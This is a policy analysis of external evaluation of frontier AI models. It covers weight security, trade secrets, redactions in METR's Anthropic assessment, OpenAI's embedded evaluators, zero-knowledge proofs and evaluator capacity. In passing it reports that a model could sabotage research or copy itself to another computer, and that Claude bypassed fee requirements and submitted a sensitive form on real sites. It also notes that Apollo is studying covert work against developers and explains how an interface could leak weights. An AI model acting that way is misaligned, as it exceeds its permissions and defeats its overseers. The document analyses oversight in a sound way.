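The assumption of independence is unrealistic, and the true chance could be lower or higher than 4.9%. If all ten bodies used the same flawed software, their leaks would tend to happen together, which would lower the chance of at least one leak. But a determined thief would look for the weakest of the ten, which would raise the chance.

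If no copy of the model leaves the developer, adding evaluators barely changes the risk of losing the weights, but evaluators' logins could still be stolen. If each of nine evaluators had a 0.5% yearly chance of losing its login, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 4.4%. The developer could cancel a stolen login, but it couldn't recall a stolen model. This is a strong reason for any law requiring deep access to specify that developers may provide it on their own systems.

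### Working on the developer's premises

The safest way to give evaluators full white-box access is probably to have them work at the developer's site, in a secure room, on the company's computers, with no way to send files out. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. The comparison suggests that foreign inspectors can examine very sensitive sites, but nuclear inspectors work under an international system that doesn't exist for AI.

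Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site work too, but in March 2025 they called it "currently unfeasible" without such a system. They expected governments, fearing espionage, to resist letting foreigners near sensitive AI systems. In the meantime they recommended voluntary on-site evaluations, which they thought were already technically feasible. Anthropic has since started bringing in embedded evaluators. Compulsory inspections across borders still look difficult, given that the American government restricted foreigners' access to Mythos.

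Company hardware helps protect the weights only if the developer controls what the evaluator can do with it. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving each evaluator only the access they need, splitting sensitive tasks between people, and recording who opened which files. Evaluators working on site may also learn where the weights are and who looks after them. A dishonest evaluator could use this knowledge later, so on-site evaluators still need background checks.

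Developers can also watch for suspicious behaviour. Hurel and colleagues recommend recording sessions and reviewing patterns of questions. But a full record would show the developer exactly how the evaluator runs its tests, and the EU's Code limits such monitoring by forbidding signatories to store or analyse evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. A reasonable compromise would be to monitor how much data an evaluator takes out and keep the contents sealed unless there is evidence of a breach.

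Limiting how fast data can be transferred can help prevent theft because models are so large. For example, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take about 93 days to copy over a connection limited to one megabit per second. That connection could still easily carry an evaluator's questions and the model's answers. At one gigabit per second, copying the model would take just over two hours.

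### Remote interfaces and secure enclaves

Evaluators who can't visit the developer could run tests through a specially designed interface. Casper and colleagues describe one that gives evaluators complete access to a mock model, on which they write and debug their tests. They then submit the tests to the developer's system, which runs them on the real model and returns the results, so the evaluators never have direct access to the real weights.

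Such an interface is hard to design because it can reveal the weights even if the evaluator never receives the file. Suppose that one layer of a model multiplies a list of numbers by a grid of weights, and the evaluator can choose the list and see the result. Entering a one followed by zeros reveals the first column of the grid. Moving the one along a place reveals the second. If the layer takes 10,000 numbers, the evaluator could copy the whole grid in 10,000 tries. A safe interface would have to block this while allowing legitimate tests of the same layer. Casper and colleagues consider how to design one an open research problem.

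A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't see. It could let a developer run a model on someone else's hardware without exposing the weights, and could also keep the evaluator's tests hidden from the developer.

Tlaie and Farrell thought enclaves were the most promising technical solution for protecting a model during remote tests, but did not know whether they could handle models with billions of weights. Ten months later, Charnock and colleagues still thought such tools needed to become more efficient and less burdensome. The best-equipped attackers might also learn something from an enclave's power use or timing. Homomorphic encryption would let a computer work on a model without decrypting it, but Tlaie and Farrell judged it far from ready for modern language models.

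### Credentials and evaluators' duties

The simplest protections for remote access are familiar from banking. Logins should require a physical security key as well as a password, work only for the agreed tests, and expire when the assessment ends. In the matrix, Hurel and colleagues give a separate column to access that continues after the job ends, because forgotten accounts are easy to exploit.

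The March theft from METR shows the limits of expiry dates for keys. The attacker had set up lasting access to the server where the key was stored, so replacing the key every week might have given the attacker a new one. A spending alert would probably have worked better, and METR has since added alerts where it can. Developers could help by putting limits on the keys they issue.

Evaluators should have to meet security standards before they receive powerful access keys. Hurel and colleagues propose assessing evaluators' security in advance, vetting their staff, and requiring them to destroy data and report breaches. These requirements are sensible, but they cost money, and small evaluators may struggle to meet them. A developer could also set the standard so high that no critical evaluator qualified, which is a good reason to have someone else decide whether an evaluator has met it.

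Contracts and penalties discourage carelessness but can't bring back stolen weights. They could also make evaluators afraid to speak up, so Tlaie and Farrell want confidentiality rules to leave whistleblower protections intact. If a login is stolen, a duty to tell the developer within hours would probably do more good than a large fine months later, because the developer could quickly cut off the thief's access.

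## Trade secrets and what evaluators may publish

A developer can cancel a stolen login but can't make an evaluator forget how it trains its models. Training methods are also much easier to carry away than weights, because a technique may fit in a text message, while a large model could take months to copy over a slow connection. An evaluator who understands a technique can later explain it to a new employer without copying a file or leaving a trace in an access log.

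These methods are worth a lot of money. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. One of its examples is FlashAttention, a faster way to do one step of a model's calculations, with a claimed speedup of 7.6 times. Its inventors published it, but if a company had kept it secret, one well-informed visitor could have given away the main idea in a few sentences. Even a list of ideas that a developer had tried and abandoned could save a rival months of experiments.

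A developer can sue over a leaked secret, but it would have to show that a rival got the idea from the evaluator and didn't think of it independently. That is hard to prove when several companies are working on the same problems.

Developers' own employees are probably a bigger source of leaks than evaluators, because they know far more and can leave for a competitor. But evaluators, unlike employees, may work for several rivals at once. METR finished an assessment inside Anthropic on 29 October 2026, and OpenAI announced an agreement with METR 18 days later. An evaluator could accidentally reveal a secret by asking OpenAI's engineers an oddly specific question about a technique seen at Anthropic.

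### The mutual privacy problem

Evaluators also have reasons to keep their tests secret. If a developer sees the questions in a test, the questions may end up in the training data for its next model, and a high score might then show only that the model has memorized the answers. Some tests of hacking ability or biological knowledge also contain information that would be dangerous if it leaked.

Remote testing makes it hard to hide the questions from the developer, because they pass through its servers. Bucknall and colleagues give this as a reason OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and not on the version whose questions are fully held back.

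Bucknall and colleagues call this conflict a "mutual privacy problem". Let *P*ₘ be the information that the model's developer wants to hide from the evaluator, and *R*ₑ the information that the evaluator needs from the developer. If the two sets overlap (*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅), there is a privacy problem. It is mutual if the evaluator also wants to hide something that the developer needs (*P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅).

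Evaluators may need a lot of information that developers want to keep secret, including a model's architecture, how it was trained, and exactly which version they are testing. They may also need to search the training data. GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams, looked like a sign of general reasoning. It would be less impressive if the training data contained many similar drawings, but only someone with access to the data could check. Developers have several reasons to refuse such a search, including the cost of assembling the data and privacy law. Bucknall and colleagues add that secrecy may help a developer defend itself against copyright claims, which is a much worse reason to refuse.

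On the evaluator's side, the overlap comes from the monitoring that developers use to catch thieves, which can also reveal the tests.

For example, checking whether a model has already seen a test requires comparing the test questions with the training data, but evaluators don't want to share the questions and developers don't want to share the data. Cryptographers have a partial solution called private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items they have in common without revealing the rest. It works well for exact copies but would miss reworded questions, which are common on the internet.

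In 2026 several organisations began hiding tests from developers. Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark in which the secure computation alone took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for tests by governments. MLCommons, an industry consortium, takes the simpler approach of keeping spare sets of prompts for its AILuminate benchmark to replace the ones in use.

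If an evaluator hides its prompts from the developer, the developer can't easily check whether a surprising result came from a faulty test. It would also have more trouble noticing a thief using the evaluator's account.

These methods suit an evaluator who sends questions from outside. Embedded evaluators have less privacy because they work in the developer's building and often on its computers, where the developer can usually see what they are doing. They learn more about the developer this way, but can also reveal more to it about how they test.

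### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most informative case so far is METR's work inside Anthropic. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions.

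From 12 August to 29 October, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, its first assessment of this kind. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, Bot Mutiny reports. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. According to Brinsa, METR worked entirely from records and conversations and didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

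One useful record was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which let METR include models the company never released. An outsider who watched only public launches would have missed these models, even though staff may have been using them to build the next model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers "well-specified" tasks, in which it is clear what the model has to do and whether it succeeded. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October, but was very uncertain about this figure. It was much more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup.

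Part of this case is public. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. It estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4.

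A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the public benchmark data don't establish that progress has doubled in speed. METR's judgment also depended on evidence that readers can't see.

### What readers lost

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. METR's contract also let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.

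Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and warned that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

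Anthropic's reason is plausible. Its chief executive has called for the whole industry to slow down, so publishing instructions for speeding up would be odd. But the same redactions protect its lead over competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month.

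The redactions do more harm because much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR reports that the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it all together. Ambiguous evidence benefits most from extra readers, who may notice an explanation that a team of two or three people missed. Outside readers also cannot repeat an analysis of data that Anthropic has blacked out, and Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. (Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.)

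Still, the public learned more than it would have from Anthropic alone, because METR could publish its own estimate, describe its doubts, and show roughly where the hidden evidence mattered. METR had been more comfortable with the cuts to Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, which it found justified on balance after reading the report with and without them (METR, 2025). For a later sabotage report, it again read the full text and judged the redactions on four criteria (METR, 2026). An evaluator who reads the full text can at least catch a company that calls a passage confidential because it is embarrassing.

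### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** is investigating whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice. It has a team of six at the company for four months.
- **Goodfire**, which specialises in interpretability, is examining models' internals to monitor training and find faults.
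- **METR** is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from rewards). The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce** is spending six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

OpenAI's protocols cover on-site security, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Depending on the assessment, outside assessors may see model checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible.

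Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose its evaluators well but has not kept its promise. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In its November statement, OpenAI offered only "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Within those limits, though, METR may be able to do more at OpenAI than it did at Anthropic, because it can run its own experiments on checkpoints and choose what to look for.

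The projects also have different audiences. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. The work may make the models safer, but it gives the public less independent assurance than a report that Apollo or METR writes for outside readers.

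Apollo has published the most detail about what it may disclose. Its two reports will include a list of questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential condition.

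Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm this in writing or would have to find the gap in the logs itself. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

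The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks that turn out to be wrong, and a signed statement is better evidence than gossip. But the rule also gives OpenAI power over the kind of evidence embedded evaluators are best placed to collect. METR's report on Anthropic included informal staff polls and researchers' remarks about how AI had changed their work. Under Apollo's terms, similar material would need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence.

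Even so, these terms are better than OpenAI's earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. A legal team can reasonably check for trade secrets, but a communications team looks after the company's image, so it is a poor choice to decide what an independent evaluator may publish.

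| Assessment | Developer's power over publication | What the evaluator can disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| **METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026** | OpenAI had to approve the post | METR disclosed that OpenAI's approval was necessary |
| **METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026** | Anthropic could block publication or remove any passage | METR disclosed the veto, and that Anthropic removed nothing |
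| **METR inside Anthropic, November 2026** | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but not veto conclusions | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| **Apollo inside OpenAI, from November 2026** | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and its staff's statements need attestation or independent evidence | How redactions and refused attestations limit the conclusions |

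A developer with broad powers over what an evaluator publishes may use them lightly, as Anthropic did in October. Weeks later, Anthropic removed far more under a narrower right to redact non-public information. The difference probably comes from METR's access. METR learned much more from eleven weeks of internal data than from reading one section of a risk report, so Anthropic had more to redact.

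### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October, five weeks before it announced these terms, OpenAI disclosed that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

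The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

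Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still share something the company has not cleared.

The case matters for embedded evaluation even if OpenAI was right. Evaluators depend on employees to explain the records and mention unrecorded problems. Employees who have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs may say less, and an evaluator might not notice what they leave out. A developer could reduce the problem by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with evaluators, and by letting them ask for a ruling on borderline cases without risking their jobs. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers have since found the conditions for the embedded assessors unacceptable.

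### Confidentiality and cooling-off periods

The most basic protection for trade secrets is a duty to keep them confidential. METR (2026) describes how it sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. This should make accidental leaks less likely, and it limits what a dishonest employee could learn.

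The silo also limits METR's ability to check its own work, because a colleague outside it may have spotted the same pattern at another company but can't be told enough to say so. Confidentiality rules work only while people follow them, and they can't make someone who later joins a competitor forget an idea.

Cooling-off periods deal with that problem by making evaluators wait before they take certain jobs. They work better in AI than in many industries because AI secrets go out of date quickly. If better methods halve the computing power needed every eight months, then after a year the newest methods would need about 35% as much as the ones the evaluator saw, and after two years about 13%. By then the evaluator's knowledge would be worth much less to a leading company, though a company far behind could still profit from it.

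A waiting period before evaluators can join a competing developer does not stop them from passing on secrets in the meantime. It may also be hard to enforce, because California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, generally won't uphold contracts that bar people from working for a competitor. Developers could pay evaluators during the wait, but the evaluators would then be taking money from a company they had assessed.

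### Who gets to see the full text

Readers who see a notice that a developer has redacted something know to be careful, but they still don't have the evidence. Sometimes they can't even learn from the notice what kind of evidence is missing. METR found, for example, that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe clearly without giving away the secret.

A contract could require the developer to restore each redacted passage by a fixed date unless it can justify a longer delay, since a training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in two years. Outsiders could then check whether the evaluator had interpreted the evidence well, and the developer would have to consider how its reasons for redacting would look later. The restored passages would come too late to affect decisions about the models in the original report.

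Someone else has to read the full version in time for those decisions. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, then a public one that included non-public information only if the companies had approved it. A law could follow this example and require developers to give the private version to a regulator. The EU can already demand documents from developers, but Illinois will let state officials see only redacted audit reports. Illinois could fix this fairly easily, as governments already handle confidential business information in banking and medicine.

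A regulator who sees everything can check whether a redaction hides a danger, and can act on the danger without publishing the secret. But the public has to trust the regulator as well as the evaluator, and there are doubts about public agencies' expertise and political independence. Developers might also avoid looking for risks if they had to report whatever they found. METR has acknowledged this problem in a proposal for tiered disclosure, according to an automated summary on PulseAugur. The proposal mentions governments, outside researchers and trusted intermediaries as possible readers.

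It would be useful for a second evaluator to read evidence like Anthropic's. If Apollo had read the same private data as METR and separately reached a similar estimate, outsiders would have better grounds to believe it. However, another group of people would then know the secrets.

### Proving which model answered

Cryptography can solve the narrower problem of letting an evaluator confirm that it is testing the model the developer says it is, while the developer keeps the weights secret. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer has an incentive to swap models, using a cautious one for the evaluation and a more useful one for customers. An evaluator can rely on a version number only if the developer reports it honestly.

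A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes how to apply one to a model's answers:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model, such as a cryptographic hash. This is a short string calculated from the weights. Changing even one weight would change the string, but nobody can use the string to recover the weights.
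2. The evaluator sends the model a question.
3. The developer returns the answer with a proof that the committed model produced it from that question.
4. The evaluator checks the proof. If the developer used a different model, the check fails.

The main practical obstacle to such proofs has been the computing power they need. Proving a calculation usually takes much more computing power than doing it, and large models do an enormous number of calculations for every word.

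If the developer also provided proofs for some of its answers to ordinary users, the evaluator could confirm that customers were getting the model it had tested. Otherwise, the proofs show only which model answered the evaluator, and the developer could still give customers a different one. Proofs also would not reveal a loosened filter or a new tool unless the commitment covered the whole system.

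The proof doesn't show that the model is safe or that the evaluator asked the right questions. It also doesn't hide the questions from the developer, who needs them to run the model, so an evaluator who wanted to keep them secret would need another technique, such as a secure enclave. A proof wouldn't have helped readers of METR's November report either, because Anthropic's secrets there were in internal data and interviews about its research. A hash of a model's weights couldn't show whether METR had interpreted that material correctly.

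## Whether there are enough evaluators and enough time

Opponents of a mandate predict that finished models would sit idle while developers waited for a handful of qualified evaluators. Whether this happens depends mainly on what the law requires. Today's evaluators could probably review every large developer twice a year, but they couldn't thoroughly test every major release for every catastrophic risk. If developers had to wait for such a test, long queues could form well before the evaluators ran out of capacity.

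### How many evaluators there are

Brundage and colleagues based their estimate of a few hundred people on public information about the main organisations. In January 2026 they estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. By September METR had about 35 people.

Many of these people wouldn't be available for compulsory assessments. Some are managers, and others spend their time inventing new tests. The British institute is the largest group, but it works for a government with its own priorities, and a developer can't hire it to meet Illinois's requirements.

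The same organisations also keep getting the work. METR, which has about 35 people, assesses two of the largest developers, through a team inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. It also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office, which supervises both companies, on how to assess loss of control.

Good evaluators are expensive. METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers between $286,000 and $503,000 a year, which a non-profit would be unlikely to pay if qualified candidates were plentiful.

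Legal risk could reduce the number of available evaluators further. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors have far less money than developers, and that a company could sue over an honest report that hurt its share price. Auditors might then turn down the riskiest models, the ones that most need outside review. The paper suggests legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as someone is still liable for a disaster.

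Politics could rule out some of the other evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members have long worried about AI. A government could reasonably want evaluators with a wider range of views. But if it excluded everyone with such ties before replacements were ready, it would lose many of the most experienced people.

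### Accenture and other newcomers

The largest new entrant is Accenture. Faculty, its specialist AI business, will lead its evaluation work at Anthropic. The work will include attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic says the evaluators will also observe models during training.

Each company plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year. If an evaluator costs $800,000 a year, Accenture's share alone would pay for 250 people, several times the combined staff of METR and Apollo. The $800,000 is about twice the middle of METR's advertised pay range, which leaves room for computing and overheads.

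That is an upper limit, because neither company has said how much of the money will go to evaluators. Some of the new staff may also come from METR or the British institute, which would move expertise around without adding any. Audit teams may need to be large, too. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody else can audit that role's work.

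The field can train people, though. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes hiring researchers from top PhD programmes and giving permanent jobs to some of its best contractors. Brundage and colleagues want to offer extra training to academics, including graduate students who could use the income. They also propose consortia in which an accounting firm could check governance and records while a small laboratory tests the model.

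Cotra finds that there are no settled methods for assessing the risk of loss of control, and money and training won't by themselves produce them. Fifty more people using poor methods might write more reports without learning much more about that risk.

### How many assessments a mandate would require

Frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days, or slightly more than three times a year. Suppose the law covers six developers, each releases four major models a year, and every release needs an outside assessment. That makes 24 assessments a year. If a team of six spends six weeks on each, the total is 24 × 6 × 6 = 864 person-weeks. If each evaluator works 46 weeks a year, this requires about 19 full-time evaluators.

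Six people working for six weeks is 36 person-weeks per assessment, which is in the range of recent embedded work. METR's assessment inside Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks and covered one question. Apollo's project at OpenAI, with six people working for four months, will take about 100. Tests just before a release have usually been much quicker. Brundage and colleagues say that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days, whereas certification in aviation takes months.

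The total rises quickly if the law asks for more:

| Illustrative requirement | Person-weeks a year | Full-time evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| **Six developers, 24 releases, one team of six for six weeks** | 864 | 19 |
| **The same, with each team staying 17 weeks** | 2,448 | 53 |
| **Six developers, with a separate six-week team for each of four risks** | 3,456 | 75 |
| **Twelve developers, with a separate six-week team for each of four risks** | 6,912 | 150 |
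| **Six developers, with a separate 17-week team for each of four risks** | 9,792 | 213 |

The field has ample capacity for the first row, but the last row would require most of the people in the field, including many who work for governments.

Past output suggests that even the first row may be optimistic. The British institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, or roughly 10 to 15 a year, with a staff that grew to more than 100. The staff also did a lot of research, so the figures don't show how many people each assessment needed. The American government's centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 on a much smaller budget, but some of them may have been narrow. "One assessment" can mean a few days of questions about hacking or several months of work inside a company, so legislators can't know how many evaluators a law will need unless they specify which kind it requires.

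Brundage and colleagues similarly think that the field couldn't immediately meet demand if every frontier developer asked for an audit at the highest level of assurance, but that it could probably cover the lower levels by drawing on people from neighbouring fields. They warn that impossible demands encourage auditors to cut corners.

Developers could also stop wasting evaluators' time. Brundage and colleagues describe software faults that appear only after hours of testing, severe limits on how many questions an evaluator can send, and model updates partway through testing that make earlier results useless. Keeping the model stable and raising the limit might add as much capacity as hiring several more evaluators. Developers have to supply some labour themselves. Anthropic has said that working with METR required significant science and engineering support from its own staff.

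### Why queues form before evaluators run out

Having 19 evaluators for 19 evaluators' worth of work would not be enough, because the work doesn't arrive evenly. Suppose one team handles one test at a time, in order of arrival. If *T* is the average length of a test and *u* is the share of the team's time in use, then in the simplest queueing model the average wait before a test starts is

*T* × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*).

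At 80% use, for example, *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so a two-week test waits an average of eight weeks. Waits get this long because a team can't use quiet weeks in March to run the tests requested during a rush in April.

A longer test also means a longer wait. A six-week assessment would wait 24 weeks at the same level of use.

Several teams that share one queue do much better, as shown in the last column, which uses the standard extension of the same model to four teams.

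| Share of capacity in use | Average wait for a two-week test, one team | The same, four interchangeable teams |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 2 weeks | About 1 day |
| **80%** | 8 weeks | About 1.5 weeks |
| **90%** | 18 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Evaluators can share the work only if any team can run any test. The private evaluators mostly specialise, and a team of biologists can't replace specialists in scheming. If only one organisation can run a certain kind of test, the middle column is closer to what developers would face.

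In this queueing model, requests arrive at random, test lengths vary widely, nobody drops out or jumps the queue, and the process runs long enough for the average wait to settle. Some of these assumptions make the estimated waits too long. If every test took exactly two weeks, the average wait for one team busy 80% of the time would fall from eight weeks to four. Developers also know roughly when an AI model will be ready and could book a slot months ahead.

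Other features of the industry would make the waits longer. Companies may rush out models to answer a rival's launch, so that several need testing at once. Legal deadlines have the same effect. The six companies in the White House Accord all promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and in Illinois the audit duty starts on the same day for every developer that already qualifies. (The Accord may add less new work than it seems to, because OpenAI counts its agreements with Apollo, METR and two others toward its promise, as Mowshowitz notes.)

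Waiting for an outside assessor doesn't always delay a release. If a developer would spend four weeks on its own final tests anyway, an assessor who starts after two weeks and finishes in another two adds no delay. But with only one team, busy 90% of the time, the wait and the test would take 20 weeks. A typical developer releases its next major model after about 16 weeks, so the successor would be ready before the team had finished testing the original.

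Keeping waits short requires spare capacity. The 24 assessments in the example would take about 24 evaluators working at 80% of capacity, or 38 working at 50%. Somebody has to pay the evaluators during quiet weeks, though they can spend that time developing better tests.

### What happened with medical devices

The European Union has already tried a stricter certification law without enough certifiers. Private companies called notified bodies check many medical devices before manufacturers can sell them in the EU. After a French company was caught filling breast implants with industrial silicone, the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021. Manufacturers had to get new certificates for many devices already on the market, and the notified bodies had to qualify again before they could issue any.

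The European Commission gave the figures in January 2023, when it proposed to postpone the deadlines:

- In April 2022, 22,793 certificates issued under the old rules were still valid. Of these, 17,095 were due to expire in the first five months of 2024.
- By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new rules, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates.
- The notified bodies expected to reach about 7,000 certificates by May 2024 if they continued at the same pace.
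- Only 36 notified bodies had qualified under the new rules.

In surveys at the time, notified bodies commonly reported taking 13 to 18 months to issue a certificate. The Commission feared that hospitals would run short of devices. It blamed both the notified bodies and the manufacturers, many of whom had not prepared properly for the new rules.

In March 2023 the EU moved the deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and to the end of 2028 for most others. To get the extra time, manufacturers had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by September 2024. Some older devices will therefore not have to comply fully until more than seven years after the law took effect in 2021.

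The EU's experience shows the risk of combining stricter rules, newly licensed assessors and one deadline for everyone. The EU increased certifiers' work and cut their number at the same time. A frontier AI law would repeat the mistake if it required a licence before any licensing body existed.

But notified bodies had to replace tens of thousands of certificates, while six AI developers might need only 24 assessments a year. A law could also exempt existing models, so there need not be a backlog when it took effect. And frontier developers are few and rich, whereas many device makers are small companies that struggled with the paperwork.

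AI would be harder in other ways. Notified bodies had decades of experience and detailed technical standards to work from. A wait of 13 to 18 months is bad for the maker of a hip implant, but an AI model could go through four or five generations in that time. The EU could let manufacturers keep selling older devices while they waited for new certificates. A developer with a new model has no old certificate to extend, so a regulator with too few evaluators would have to delay the model's release or allow it without the required test.

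### Risks that begin before release

Medical devices are also a poor comparison because an implant can't hurt a patient before it is used, while an AI model can endanger the public when it is still inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, makes this argument about consumer products in general. Testing before sale suits cars, toys and medical devices because most of the danger is to the people who use them.

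METR describes several ways a model could cause harm while it is still being developed. Someone could steal the weights, or an employee could misuse a model that nobody outside the company knows about. The model could also pursue a goal of its own while staff were using it, for example by sabotaging their research or copying itself to another computer. A test at the end of development comes too late to prevent any of these.

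Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder examples. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and it bypassed token or fee requirements for accessing data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The effects were minimal, but Claude was acting on real systems while the company's staff tested and used it, which a check before public release wouldn't reliably prevent.

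A requirement to test every model just before release could therefore delay developers and still miss some of the worst dangers. It could even make one of them worse, because if a finished model sits on the company's servers for ten weeks, thieves have ten more weeks to steal it, and staff may use it in the meantime.

METR thinks testing before release is probably necessary to prevent misuse by customers, but it wants companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier too, at the latest before staff start using a model widely. It also wants companies to forecast what the next model will be able to do and to secure the weights before training anything more powerful.

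### Ways to need fewer evaluators

The same six illustrative developers would need very different numbers of evaluators under different rules. Each assessment below again takes a team of six people six weeks.

| Arrangement | Assessments a year | Full-time evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| **A full test before every major release** | 24 | 19 |
| **The same, but half the releases are exempt as similar to earlier models** | 12 | 9 |
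| **A review of each developer every six months** | 12 | 9 |
| **Automated tests for every release, and one full assessment of each developer a year** | 6 | 5, plus the people who maintain the automated tests |
| **A team of six inside each developer all year** | Continuous | 36 |

Evaluators can plan periodic reviews well ahead, which avoids most of the queue, and can include models that only the developer's staff use. Anthropic already publishes a risk report every three to six months, separately from the documents it issues with each model. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report to assess whole companies at regular intervals rather than at each launch. Evaluators can also save time by reading the developer's own evidence, as Jurkovic and colleagues did in October.

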